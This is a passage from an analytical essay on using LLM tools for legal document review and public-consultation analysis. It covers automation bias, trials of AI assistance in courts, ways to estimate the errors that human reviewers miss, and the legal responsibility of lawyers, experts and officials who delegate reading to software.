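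This test assumes that someone has already coded the factors. LLMs can do that too, but then a person has to check the coding, because a wrong "yes" for security measures would undermine every argument that relies on it. Checking a label against a passage is much quicker than reading the whole case to create one.

Another approach builds on Dung's diagrams. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had an LLM write arguments for and against a claim and give each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combined the strengths. Suppose the claim is that LeTennier's foreclosure was void, with a neutral starting value of 0.5. The LLM gives a strength of 0.8 to the supporting argument from *Erobobo*, and 0.6 to the bank's reply that it held the loan note when it sued. The support is stronger, so the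 claim's value rises:

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

A reader who opens *Erobobo* and finds that it held the opposite can set that argument's strength to zero. The attack is now stronger, and the value falls:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.2

The numbers show how much of the conclusion depends on *Erobobo*. They aren't probabilities of winning, because the strengths are only an LLM's estimates. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on general and medical questions, not legal ones, and found it about as accurate as other ways of prompting the same models. Its advantage was that people could see and change the reasons.

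A law firm or ministry could get much of this benefit without any formula by borrowing a requirement from PLAID. Bench-Capon and Staniford required every rule in the system to have a single identifiable source, such as one subsection or one case, which the officer could open from the argument. A firm or ministry could likewise require an LLM tool to fill in a row for each step of its argument, with the claim, the exact passage that supports it, and any exception that would defeat it. Simple software can check that the passage appears word for word in the source. This check would have caught the seven quotations in Louisiana if they were invented, and it would have found no source for "Tishman". A person would still have had to catch the false holding in *Erobobo*, but they would have had to read only one passage rather than the whole decision.

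Missing arguments would remain a problem. A table or diagram makes it easier to check the arguments it contains, and a lawyer may notice a claim with no reply beside it. But neither format can show a defence that both the lawyer and the software overlooked.

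## How people check the software's work, and what they miss

Most rules for delegated reading rely on a person to check the result. Officials approve the list of themes, caseworkers must read the evidence behind a summary, and a lawyer signs the brief. People catch many errors this way but miss some, even in courts. Lawfare reports that two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained hallucinations.

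### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias has two forms. People may act on a wrong answer from the software, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, a lawyer who reads only the documents a tool has marked as privileged will overlook every privileged document the tool missed.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgments. Researchers can measure it as

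weight on the advice = (final answer − own first answer) / (advice − own first answer)

Suppose an official thinks 20% of responses oppose a scheme, sees a software estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The official has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) found that pathologists also moved about halfway towards an AI's number, and further under time pressure.

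Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether following the advice is a bias. If a person and a tool are equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their answers is the best estimate, so the person is right to move halfway toward the tool's answer. People go wrong when they give the advice the same weight whether it is right or wrong, and researchers can detect this only if they know which pieces of advice are wrong.

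Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts pieces of student work with deliberately inaccurate scores. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought the score came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

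The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Changing Consult's themes also took extra work, because reviewers had to find the right tick box, whereas they only had to save to accept the themes.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found this bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work like their own, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. That is encouraging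 for lawyers and officials, although they often have less time than people in an experiment.

### A trial with real court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on legal checking. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds per requirement. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the court should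 have reduced the amount.

The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and showed passages that other software had located in the original files. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, half with the assistant and half without. They had up to ten minutes per case. The majority view of three trained research assistants counted as the correct answer.

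Students working alone were right on 88.4% of requirements, the assistant alone on 92.7%, and students with the assistant on 93.7%. Using the assistant made students about five points more accurate and cut their time per requirement from about 49 seconds to 37. But they were only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, and that difference could be chance.

The average also hides which errors the students caught:

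| Defect in the case | Cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Creditor could fix it by amending | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Only the middle row shows a large improvement. In the other rows, the assistant helped mostly by reducing false alarms. For the fixable defects, for example, students accepted 82% of valid cases, up from 69%. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but it sometimes led them to make an error that students without it had avoided.

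The real court might gain more, because it started from a worse position. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court had rejected none on these grounds. However, attorneys with four minutes might check the assistant's answers less carefully than students with ten minutes.

In a much larger trial in working courts, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and only a general technology course, and the third received the course alone. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, by 6.3% at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly.

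This is good evidence that AI can speed up courts, but weaker evidence that judges caught its errors, because litigants can't appeal over a mistake that nobody notices. The tailored training also moved judges away from using AI for open-ended legal questions, where answers take a lot of work to verify, and towards tasks such as improving text. People may find it easier to choose what to delegate than to learn to check everything AI produces.

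### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that such policies can do harm. He concludes from the evidence that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that training doesn't reliably cure their biases. The promise of a human check still makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead make agencies justify using the tool at all and produce evidence that the proposed checking works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

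Newer evidence supports his point about legitimacy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. Giving a human reviewer the final say eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation, though in some groups it only narrowed the gap. An agency could therefore win public acceptance with a cursory human review.

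His claim about deference is more doubtful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Another study found that the recommendations lost influence over time.

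This only partly answers Green, because unchanged error rates don't show that people and software do better together. Risk scores are also easier to second-guess than summaries, because a judge given a score still sees the defendant and the file, while someone who reads only a summary lacks the material to form a second opinion.

Others accept that checking often fails but blame how institutions organise it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions: the person must be able to change the outcome, understand enough about the system and its risks, be in control of their own actions, and have suitable intentions. Caseworkers in the Home Office pilot did not fully meet the second condition because their summaries had no references to the transcript. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues that failures are often outside the checker's control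 and warns against scapegoating the checker. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable checkers to be aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, is more pessimistic than Green. It argues that general-purpose AI takes over the analysis, so a person who checks it properly has to repeat the analysis and saves no time. But the students in the Los Angeles trial were faster and more accurate with the assistant, because confirming a quoted payment date takes less time than finding it in 55 pages. Whether the software saves time depends on whether an answer is easier to check than to produce. That is usually true of a cited fact but not of an omission from a summary, so the pessimistic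 view is more convincing for omissions.

### The expert who changed ten answers

In the Redgrave comparison of LLM review with a human team, the expert first labelled his sample of documents blind. The lawyers then gave him back 151 documents that he had rejected but the LLM tool had selected, along with the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline.

Keeling thinks the expert was correcting his own mistakes. The expert kept his original answer on 135 of the 151, so he was hardly deferring to the tool, and about one document in 15 needed a different label. If so, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

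Cameron suspects that persuasion explains the ten changes. No second expert judged whether the tool's reasons were right or merely convincing, and people may check a polished explanation less carefully. But his claim that the study observed automation bias goes too far, because nobody has shown that any of the changes was wrong.

Some of the ten changes might have happened even without AI, because people change their minds when they reread things. The state archivist mentioned earlier gave noticeably different answers on two occasions without any AI.

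The exercise could only improve the tool's scores, because the tool had selected all 151 documents and each change to "responsive" turned an error into a correct selection. Using the revised labels would raise its precision from 29% to 33% and its recall from 88% to 89%. Redgrave's headline figures use the blind labels, so the changes don't affect them.

Cameron proposes a test that runs in both directions, with an independent expert above the first. It could work like this:

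1. The first expert labels a sample blind.
2. The expert then rereads the documents on which he and the tool disagree, including those that he accepted and the tool rejected. He sees the tool's reasons for a random half of them.
3. A second expert, who has seen neither the reasons nor the earlier labels, judges all these documents.

If the second expert mostly agrees with the changed answers, the reasons corrected the first expert, but if he mostly agrees with the original answers, the reasons persuaded the first expert to make mistakes. The half without reasons shows how many answers the first expert changes just from rereading.

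Measuring persuasion this way would need a much larger sample, because the Redgrave sample had only nine documents that the expert accepted and the tool rejected. It would be quicker to have the tool argue for answers that both experts had independently rejected, and count how often either expert then accepted one.

### Nineteen seconds per response

Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check a response and finished 78% of responses in under a minute. The Incubator for AI calculated these figures from the time between opening one response and opening the next, so they are only rough.

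Responses that reviewers checked in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes about eight seconds, which leaves up to 12 seconds to compare it with the themes. Each question had about eight common themes, plus rarer ones. In that time, a reviewer could easily notice a wrong label on a short response, but would have to hurry to consider every theme that Consult had left unticked. Reviewers did spend more time on longer responses, and those that took over a minute averaged 70 words.

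The reviewers often added themes that Consult had left out, so they weren't simply approving its output. The evaluation doesn't show what they missed, because it didn't include responses with known errors. Any mistake that a reviewer overlooked counted as agreement with Consult and raised its score.

The Department for Transport suggests making the formal check of CAT's mapping optional, so that officials can spend their time reviewing the list of themes and reading responses for the final report. This seems the right priority, but without any check, officials might not notice if a new model or an unusual consultation made the mapping much worse. Checking a small sample would help guard against this with little effort.

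### Checks that work better

Wrong advice does more damage when people receive it before they have formed a view of their own, so reviewers should label a random sample before they see the software's answers. This takes longer per document, but it gives an error rate based on labels that the software hasn't influenced. The sample must include documents that the software set aside, as any estimate of recall requires.

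For the remaining documents, the software should show evidence that the reviewer can verify. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence could reduce that reliance. They also describe a trial in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

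A supervisor can also test the checkers by planting errors. Suppose she inserts 40 false statements into a set of summaries, keeps a list of them, and gives the summaries to her usual reviewers. They catch 26 of the planted errors and 30 real ones:

catch rate = 26 / 40 = 65%

estimated real errors = 30 / 0.65 = 46

About 16 real errors therefore remain. With only 40 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 79%, which would leave between 8 and 32 real errors. The supervisor then uses her list of planted errors to remove the ones the reviewers missed.

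The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If she plants invented dates but most of the real errors are missing qualifications, reviewers might catch only 40% of the real ones. The 30 they found would then be out of 75, leaving 45 in the summaries. She should plant several kinds of error, including omissions, which she can create by deleting an important fact from some of the summaries.

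A second reviewer or tool gives another way to estimate what is left. If one reviewer finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, then

estimated errors = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The second reviewer found 18 of the 30 errors that the first reviewer found, or 60%, and so probably found about 60% of all the errors. Since the second reviewer found 24 errors, there are probably about 40 in total. The two reviewers together found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain.

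This works only if the two miss things independently. If some errors are hard for both to find, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two LLMs that receive the same extracted text will both miss a ticked box that the extraction left out. CAT's majority vote can smooth out random variation between passes, but it can't correct a mistake that most passes share. A person who opens the original document, or a classifier trained on earlier decisions, is more likely to make different mistakes. Even two people may miss the same things if they learned the standard from the same senior lawyer.

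### When errors become rare

Checking can get worse as the software gets better. Suppose that something looks odd about 80% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. If 20% of all labels are wrong, the chance that an odd-looking label is wrong is

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.67

If only 1% are wrong, it is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.07

A reviewer who investigates odd-looking labels will usually find an error if 20% of all labels are wrong, but will usually waste time if only 1% are. After enough false alarms, a sensible person starts to let odd-looking labels pass. Boredom adds to the problem. At 19 seconds per response, a reviewer comes across an error about every minute and a half at the 20% rate, but only about every half an hour at the 1% rate. Psychologists have found a similar effect when people search images, where they miss a larger share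 of targets when the targets are rarer.

Better software can leave fewer errors overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 20% of labels are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 4% of labels remain wrong. If a new model gets only 1% wrong and reviewers catch just 30% of those, 0.7% remain wrong. But an agency that assumed its reviewers still caught 80% would expect only 0.2% to remain wrong, less than a third of the true figure.

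Planting errors also helps, because it gives reviewers something to find and keeps the measured catch rate current. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

### Who will be able to check

All these methods rely on people who can recognize a correct answer, a skill traditionally learned by reading many documents. If software takes over the first reading, junior lawyers and officials may never learn it.

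The best recent experiment found no immediate harm from using AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 law students wrote a memo summarising a legal rule from several sources. The students who used AI did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't. All the students then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used AI for the memo still did better.

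This doesn't prove that they understood the law better. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students could consult their first memo during the second task, so the AI group may have benefited partly from better notes. A closed-book test between the two tasks found no loss of comprehension, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but it had only six multiple-choice questions. Everyone then used AI to revise their second memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse, so even capable students accepted changes they should have rejected.

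The four tasks took less than three hours in total, and the researchers warn that skills may decay, or never develop, over years of use. There is little evidence on this yet. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports that a consultancy found dependence on machines is already impairing junior lawyers' judgment, but the consultancy based this on interviews with 16 senior people at law firms.

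First-level document review was never perfect training for junior lawyers either. Many reviewers are contract lawyers who may never learn how the case turned out, and in the Redgrave comparison they missed over a third of the responsive documents. Firms could replace some of this work by having juniors review the blind samples that good checking requires anyway. A sample of 1,000 documents would take a junior 25 to 32 hours at the contract reviewers' pace. A senior lawyer would have to settle disagreements between the junior and the software, and could explain each decision to the junior.

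## Who is legally responsible for delegated work

If software makes a mistake and nobody catches it, the lawyer who signed the papers or the official who made the decision is responsible. The law seldom requires these people to have read everything, but they must have taken certain steps, which differ for a lawyer handing over documents, an expert giving evidence and a minister closing a consultation.

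### What a lawyer's signature means

In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every response to a request for documents. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that they made a "reasonable inquiry" and believe the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and isn't unreasonable. If a lawyer breaks this rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

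When lawyers respond to document requests, the rule requires them to make a reasonable inquiry, not to find every relevant document. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify a production as complete if software had set aside documents nobody had read. The judge answered that the words "complete and correct" in the rule cover only the basic disclosures each side makes without being asked.

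In principle, LLM review fits this rule fairly well. A lawyer who wrote down the standard, tested the prompt on fresh documents and checked a sample of the documents the LLM set aside has made an inquiry and can describe it to a judge. Signing off on the LLM's work without such checks doesn't meet the rule, even if the results happen to be good.

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Competent lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they should check its work depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not reread them all after checking the tool's summaries of a smaller set and finding them accurate. That is sensible, though a small set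 of ordinary contracts may not reveal how the tool handles an unusual clause.

The opinion also covers supervision. Managers must set clear policies on AI, train their staff, and take reasonable care over outside vendors.

California's Senate Bill 574 goes further. From 1 January 2027, it forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). Lawyers must tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit, though the law doesn't specify how much use triggers this duty. A responsible lawyer must also personally verify every citation in a filing. Since the law covers "any citations", this seems to include a reference to page 14 of a deposition that the lawyer knows only from an AI summary. In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges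 adopted a rule that covers evidence as well as citations and allows sanctions that end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

In England and Wales, the client has more of the responsibility. The Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes, require parties to disclose "known adverse documents", which are those they know to be damaging to their case, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Lawyers must advise on this duty, cooperate with the other side over technology and satisfy themselves that claims to privilege are proper. The client then signs a certificate, and signing a false one without honestly believing it is true can be contempt of court. A party that has more than 50,000 documents to review and doesn't want to use technology-assisted review (TAR) should explain why.

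It's unclear what a company "knows" if only an LLM has processed a document. The duty concerns what people know, so an email that the LLM set aside and nobody read probably doesn't count as known. But if the LLM flagged the email as damaging and a lawyer ignored the flag, the company would have a hard time arguing that it didn't know.

### LinkedIn's error rates

On 30 June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler signed an order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* that let an LLM tool make the final decisions on responsiveness. The order has drawn a lot of attention from lawyers for that reason, though it is only 12 pages long and, as ComplexDiscovery notes, doesn't bind other judges.

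Beeler treated the tool as a form of TAR. The parties' agreed protocol for electronic documents already required LinkedIn to disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out non-responsive ones. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* explains that LinkedIn's notice about the tool met this requirement, and that nothing in the order suggests a stricter standard for generative AI.

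Cost was only one of her reasons for letting LinkedIn run its keyword searches first. The plaintiffs "did not argue or show" that the searches were deficient, according to the passage DLA Piper quotes, and courts had already let parties run keyword searches before TAR. She cited *Biomet*, a 2013 ruling about hip implants, among other cases. Search terms there had cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. The company sampled the discarded documents and estimated that 0.55% to 1.33% were responsive, or roughly 86,000 to 207,000 documents. The judge still thought that starting again would cost too much, but he had an estimate of how many responsive documents the search terms had missed.

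The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for similar information about the LLM tool: elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking its work. Beeler denied the request. LinkedIn had disclosed that it had used no training set, that the tool made the final decisions and that people were checking samples from each category of document. Robey-Phillips and Solinger report that she considered this sufficient. The number of documents alone did not justify the request, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). American judges generally disapprove of "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates how the other searched, unless someone can point to a specific deficiency.

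There is a good case for the refusal. Lawyers have never had to report error rates for contract reviewers, who missed more than the LLM tool did in the Redgrave comparison. If judges demanded figures only from parties that use software, some would go back to a worse method that nobody measures. The parties can also argue over each figure, including who drew the sample and whether the expert labelled it correctly, and both clients pay for that. The plaintiffs could have asked for metrics when they negotiated the protocol. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want such figures to write specific requirements into the protocol before discovery begins.

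But requiring the plaintiffs to show a deficiency is close to circular. They can't see the documents LinkedIn didn't produce, so they can rarely point to a specific failure without the figures they are asking for. Sometimes an email refers to a missing attachment, or a witness mentions a memo that nobody handed over, but a tool that misses a whole category of document may leave no such trace. LinkedIn was already sampling every category, so estimating those figures would have taken little extra work. And a person who makes thousands of responsiveness decisions can at least explain them under questioning.

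Beeler's order is easier to defend as a reading of what these parties had agreed to than as a policy for every case. The plaintiffs also asked for the wrong information. Elusion is of little use without richness, and the number of reviewers doesn't measure how good they are. An estimate of recall that included the documents the search terms had discarded would have been more useful, and a judge might have found it harder to refuse.

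A company under criminal investigation shouldn't rely too much on *Schulte*. Robey-Phillips and Solinger, who advise such companies, warn that prosecutors often ask detailed questions about review methods, and that a company has fewer procedural protections against them than in a civil lawsuit.

### The expert who used an LLM as a "sieve"

An expert witness can keep less of her methods private, because she asks the court to believe her conclusions. The leading case is *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, also reported as *v. Shell Oil*. The foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell and related companies under two federal pollution laws over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to give evidence on the history of climate science.

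Oreskes had to find the relevant documents among those the defendants had produced. Her assistant Alexander Kaurov, a computational scientist, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search them in a private Microsoft Azure environment between March and July 2025, according to the foundation's account in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The model returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers lawyers stamp on produced pages, and Oreskes reviewed the results herself. The foundation served her report in early May, so some of the AI work seems to have continued afterwards.

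The report disclosed that Oreskes had used AI and listed some search terms. In August, the foundation told Shell that nobody had stored the "experimental prompts". At her deposition in September, Oreskes said she had used the AI as a "sieve" to pick out anything that might bear on a given question. Kaurov said in a declaration that he had not kept a complete log of the prompts and outputs. The foundation also refused to list the documents it had given the tool, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

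Shell asked the court to order the foundation to produce the prompts. The foundation argued that the prompts fell outside the scope of discovery, since the tool had only flagged documents for people to read, much as TAR does. It also relied on the parties' August 2024 agreement not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". And it said it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts, and Shell already had those.

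Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected all three arguments on 18 May 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) quotes his reasoning that how Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her methodology, which the other side is entitled to examine. The agreement didn't mention AI, and he declined to read "notes" as including prompts. He rejected the claim that there were no prompts because Kaurov had used the word himself in his declaration.

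The foundation filed its objections with the district judge, who put the order on hold in early June (Clark, 2026, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), the foundation argued that Farrish had applied the general relevance test instead of the narrower rule on what experts must disclose, and that Shell had never served a formal request. It also complained that Shell had filed its motion too late and that the motion overlapped with a separate attempt to exclude Oreskes's evidence.

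In November 2026, Judge Vernon Oliver overruled every objection and upheld the whole order, adding a second reason for it. An expert's report must state "the basis" for her opinions, and he held that this includes the prompts her team used to choose what she would read. On this view, she should have disclosed the prompts with her report, without waiting for Shell to ask. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

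Prompts that nobody saved cannot be recovered, even by court order. Under Farrish's ruling, if a diligent search finds nothing more, the foundation must say so in a signed response, and the court can punish the foundation if that statement is untrue. Shell has already raised the possibility of sanctions over the incomplete log. The missing prompts may also help Shell's attempt to exclude the evidence, because Shell can argue that nobody can test how Oreskes made her selection.

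The wording of a prompt matters. If a prompt asks for documents showing that a company knew about a danger, the model might return every memo in which someone expressed worry and omit most of those in which engineers described precautions. An expert could read each document on the list fairly and still get a one-sided picture. Shell has its own copies of the documents, so it can look for omissions, but it can't tell whether the prompt caused them.

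The strongest objection to the May order is that it could lead to wider demands for disclosure. Mayer Brown calls the precedent for it thin and expects demands for every abandoned draft of a prompt. If a research assistant had picked the documents by hand, Shell's lawyers could have questioned him, but they wouldn't have received a transcript of his thoughts. The order also seems inconsistent with *Schulte*. Oreskes has to reveal how she filtered documents that she then read, while LinkedIn can withhold the error rates of a tool whose decisions people check only by sample. The courts have a reason for the difference, since Oreskes is offering an opinion as evidence and LinkedIn's lawyers aren't, but the result is still that the party with less human reading has to disclose less.

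Another federal court has taken a different view of prompts. In *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, an expert used generative AI to help research and draft his report, and a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce the whole 40-page log. Judge Anne Traum overturned part of that order on 29 September 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026). She required the plaintiff to hand over AI-written summaries of court decisions because the expert had consulted them, but she protected his questions to the AI because a question isn't a fact that an expert can consider.

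The two rulings conflict less than the headline suggests because the Nevada prompts asked for analysis and drafting, while the Connecticut prompts determined which evidence the expert saw. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) compares such a filtering prompt to a search protocol. Distinguishing prompts that filter evidence from those that ask for analysis or drafting seems sensible, though neither ruling binds the other court.

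Experts can get into trouble even without a court order. In a Texas case over a fatal 2020 explosion, an engineer testifying for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history midway through his deposition. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that one request asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The jury assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though it is unknown how much the chats affected the verdict.

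### Prompts, privilege and confidential files

Two protections in American law determine whether lawyers and clients can keep their prompts private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, particularly if it reveals a lawyer's thinking.

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, a man facing fraud charges had created about 31 documents with a public AI platform. According to National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026), the court held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents because the platform wasn't his lawyer and he had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. It also held that they weren't work product, because his lawyer hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyer's strategy.

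A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan had ruled differently in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself in a discrimination case, and her opponents asked for everything related to her use of AI. The judge refused, reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing her thoughts into one did not disclose them to an adversary. The two cases differ partly because Warner was doing a lawyer's job for herself, while Heppner had a lawyer and worked without him. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends less on the technology than on who wrote the prompts, for what purpose and under what terms of service.

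Prompts that lawyers write for a lawsuit have the best protection from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a court treated such prompts and their outputs as opinion work product, which an opponent can almost never obtain. The instructions for an LLM review would probably qualify, but lawyers can lose the protection by relying on them in court. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), publishers gave up protection for specific prompts by having a witness testify about them.

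If a party uploads the other side's files to a model, the provider might keep them or use them for training. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado ruling from March 2026, the judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's own AI materials but barred parties from uploading confidential data to an AI tool unless a contract stops the provider from training on it, limits onward disclosure and allows the user to have the data deleted (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas went further and restricted the use of publicly accessible AI tools for all discovery material, confidential or not, partly because nobody may be able to remove the data afterwards.

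People who give files to an AI tool may find it hard to promise that the files will be deleted. The Kansas defendant who gave an AI agent access to Airbnb's files was supposed to certify in writing that he could delete them from the tool. Robinson reports that the defendant offered to erase his own folder but said he couldn't vouch for the provider's backups. A large law firm would have the same difficulty if its contract with the provider didn't cover backups.

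### What officials owe to people who respond

British courts judge consultations by four rules, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case. The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them enough time. It must then take the responses "conscientiously" into account, which is the duty that software affects.

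Ministers don't have to read the responses themselves. Officials have always summarised them, and the courts accept this as long as the summary is good enough. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal product kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister isn't assumed to know what his officials know, so they must tell him whatever the law requires him to consider. The ban survived, but under this principle a serious omission from a briefing can make a decision unlawful.

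Failing to properly consider a single consultation response can make a decision unlawful. In 2018 the High Court ruled that the decision to close Wimbledon police station was unlawful because the Mayor of London's policing office had not conscientiously considered points made by one resident, Paul Kohler. His response would have made no visible difference to a count of the themes raised in the consultation.

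Officials can also take most decisions in a minister's name, under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona*, but some statutes require the minister to decide personally. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from custody, because a junior minister had made the 1973 order detaining him, which the Secretary of State should have considered himself. The *Carltona* principle works because officials answer to the minister, who answers to Parliament. Software can't be accountable in this way, and Parliament has sometimes passed separate legislation for it. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

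American agencies have a more explicit duty to reply. They must consider relevant comments on a draft rule and publish the rule's basis and purpose. Courts also require them to answer significant comments, roughly those that would require a change to the rule if they were right. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer.

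An agency head can rely on staff to do the reading. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which is unrelated to the Colorado case, the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but that "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it first. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that agencies may usually delegate decisions to their own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. Under these rulings, software that groups comments for an official to read is probably a tool. If a contractor's software decided which comments were significant, and nobody looked at the rest, the agency's legal position would be much weaker.

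No court in either country appears to have ruled on whether a machine-written summary can satisfy these duties. I think it can, provided the summary contains the points that matter and someone with authority considers them. Courts have tolerated summaries by tired and hurried officials for decades, and it would be strange to insist on human reading where software does it better. A bare count of themes is much riskier, because both duties concern what people argued rather than how many argued it.

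The opposing view is that conscientious consideration requires a person to engage with what people wrote, and that reading a summary of 50,000 responses doesn't count. This has some force when people are describing how a cut in benefits would affect them. Taken literally, though, it would also rule out the summaries that ministers have always used.

The first successful challenge will probably be about a specific omission rather than a general objection to AI. Someone who responds to a public consultation has an advantage over a party in a lawsuit, because she knows what she wrote. If she made an important point and the government's reply doesn't mention it, she can ask a court to find out whether anyone considered it. Officials would then need more evidence than a label next to her response.

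### When a judge uses the software

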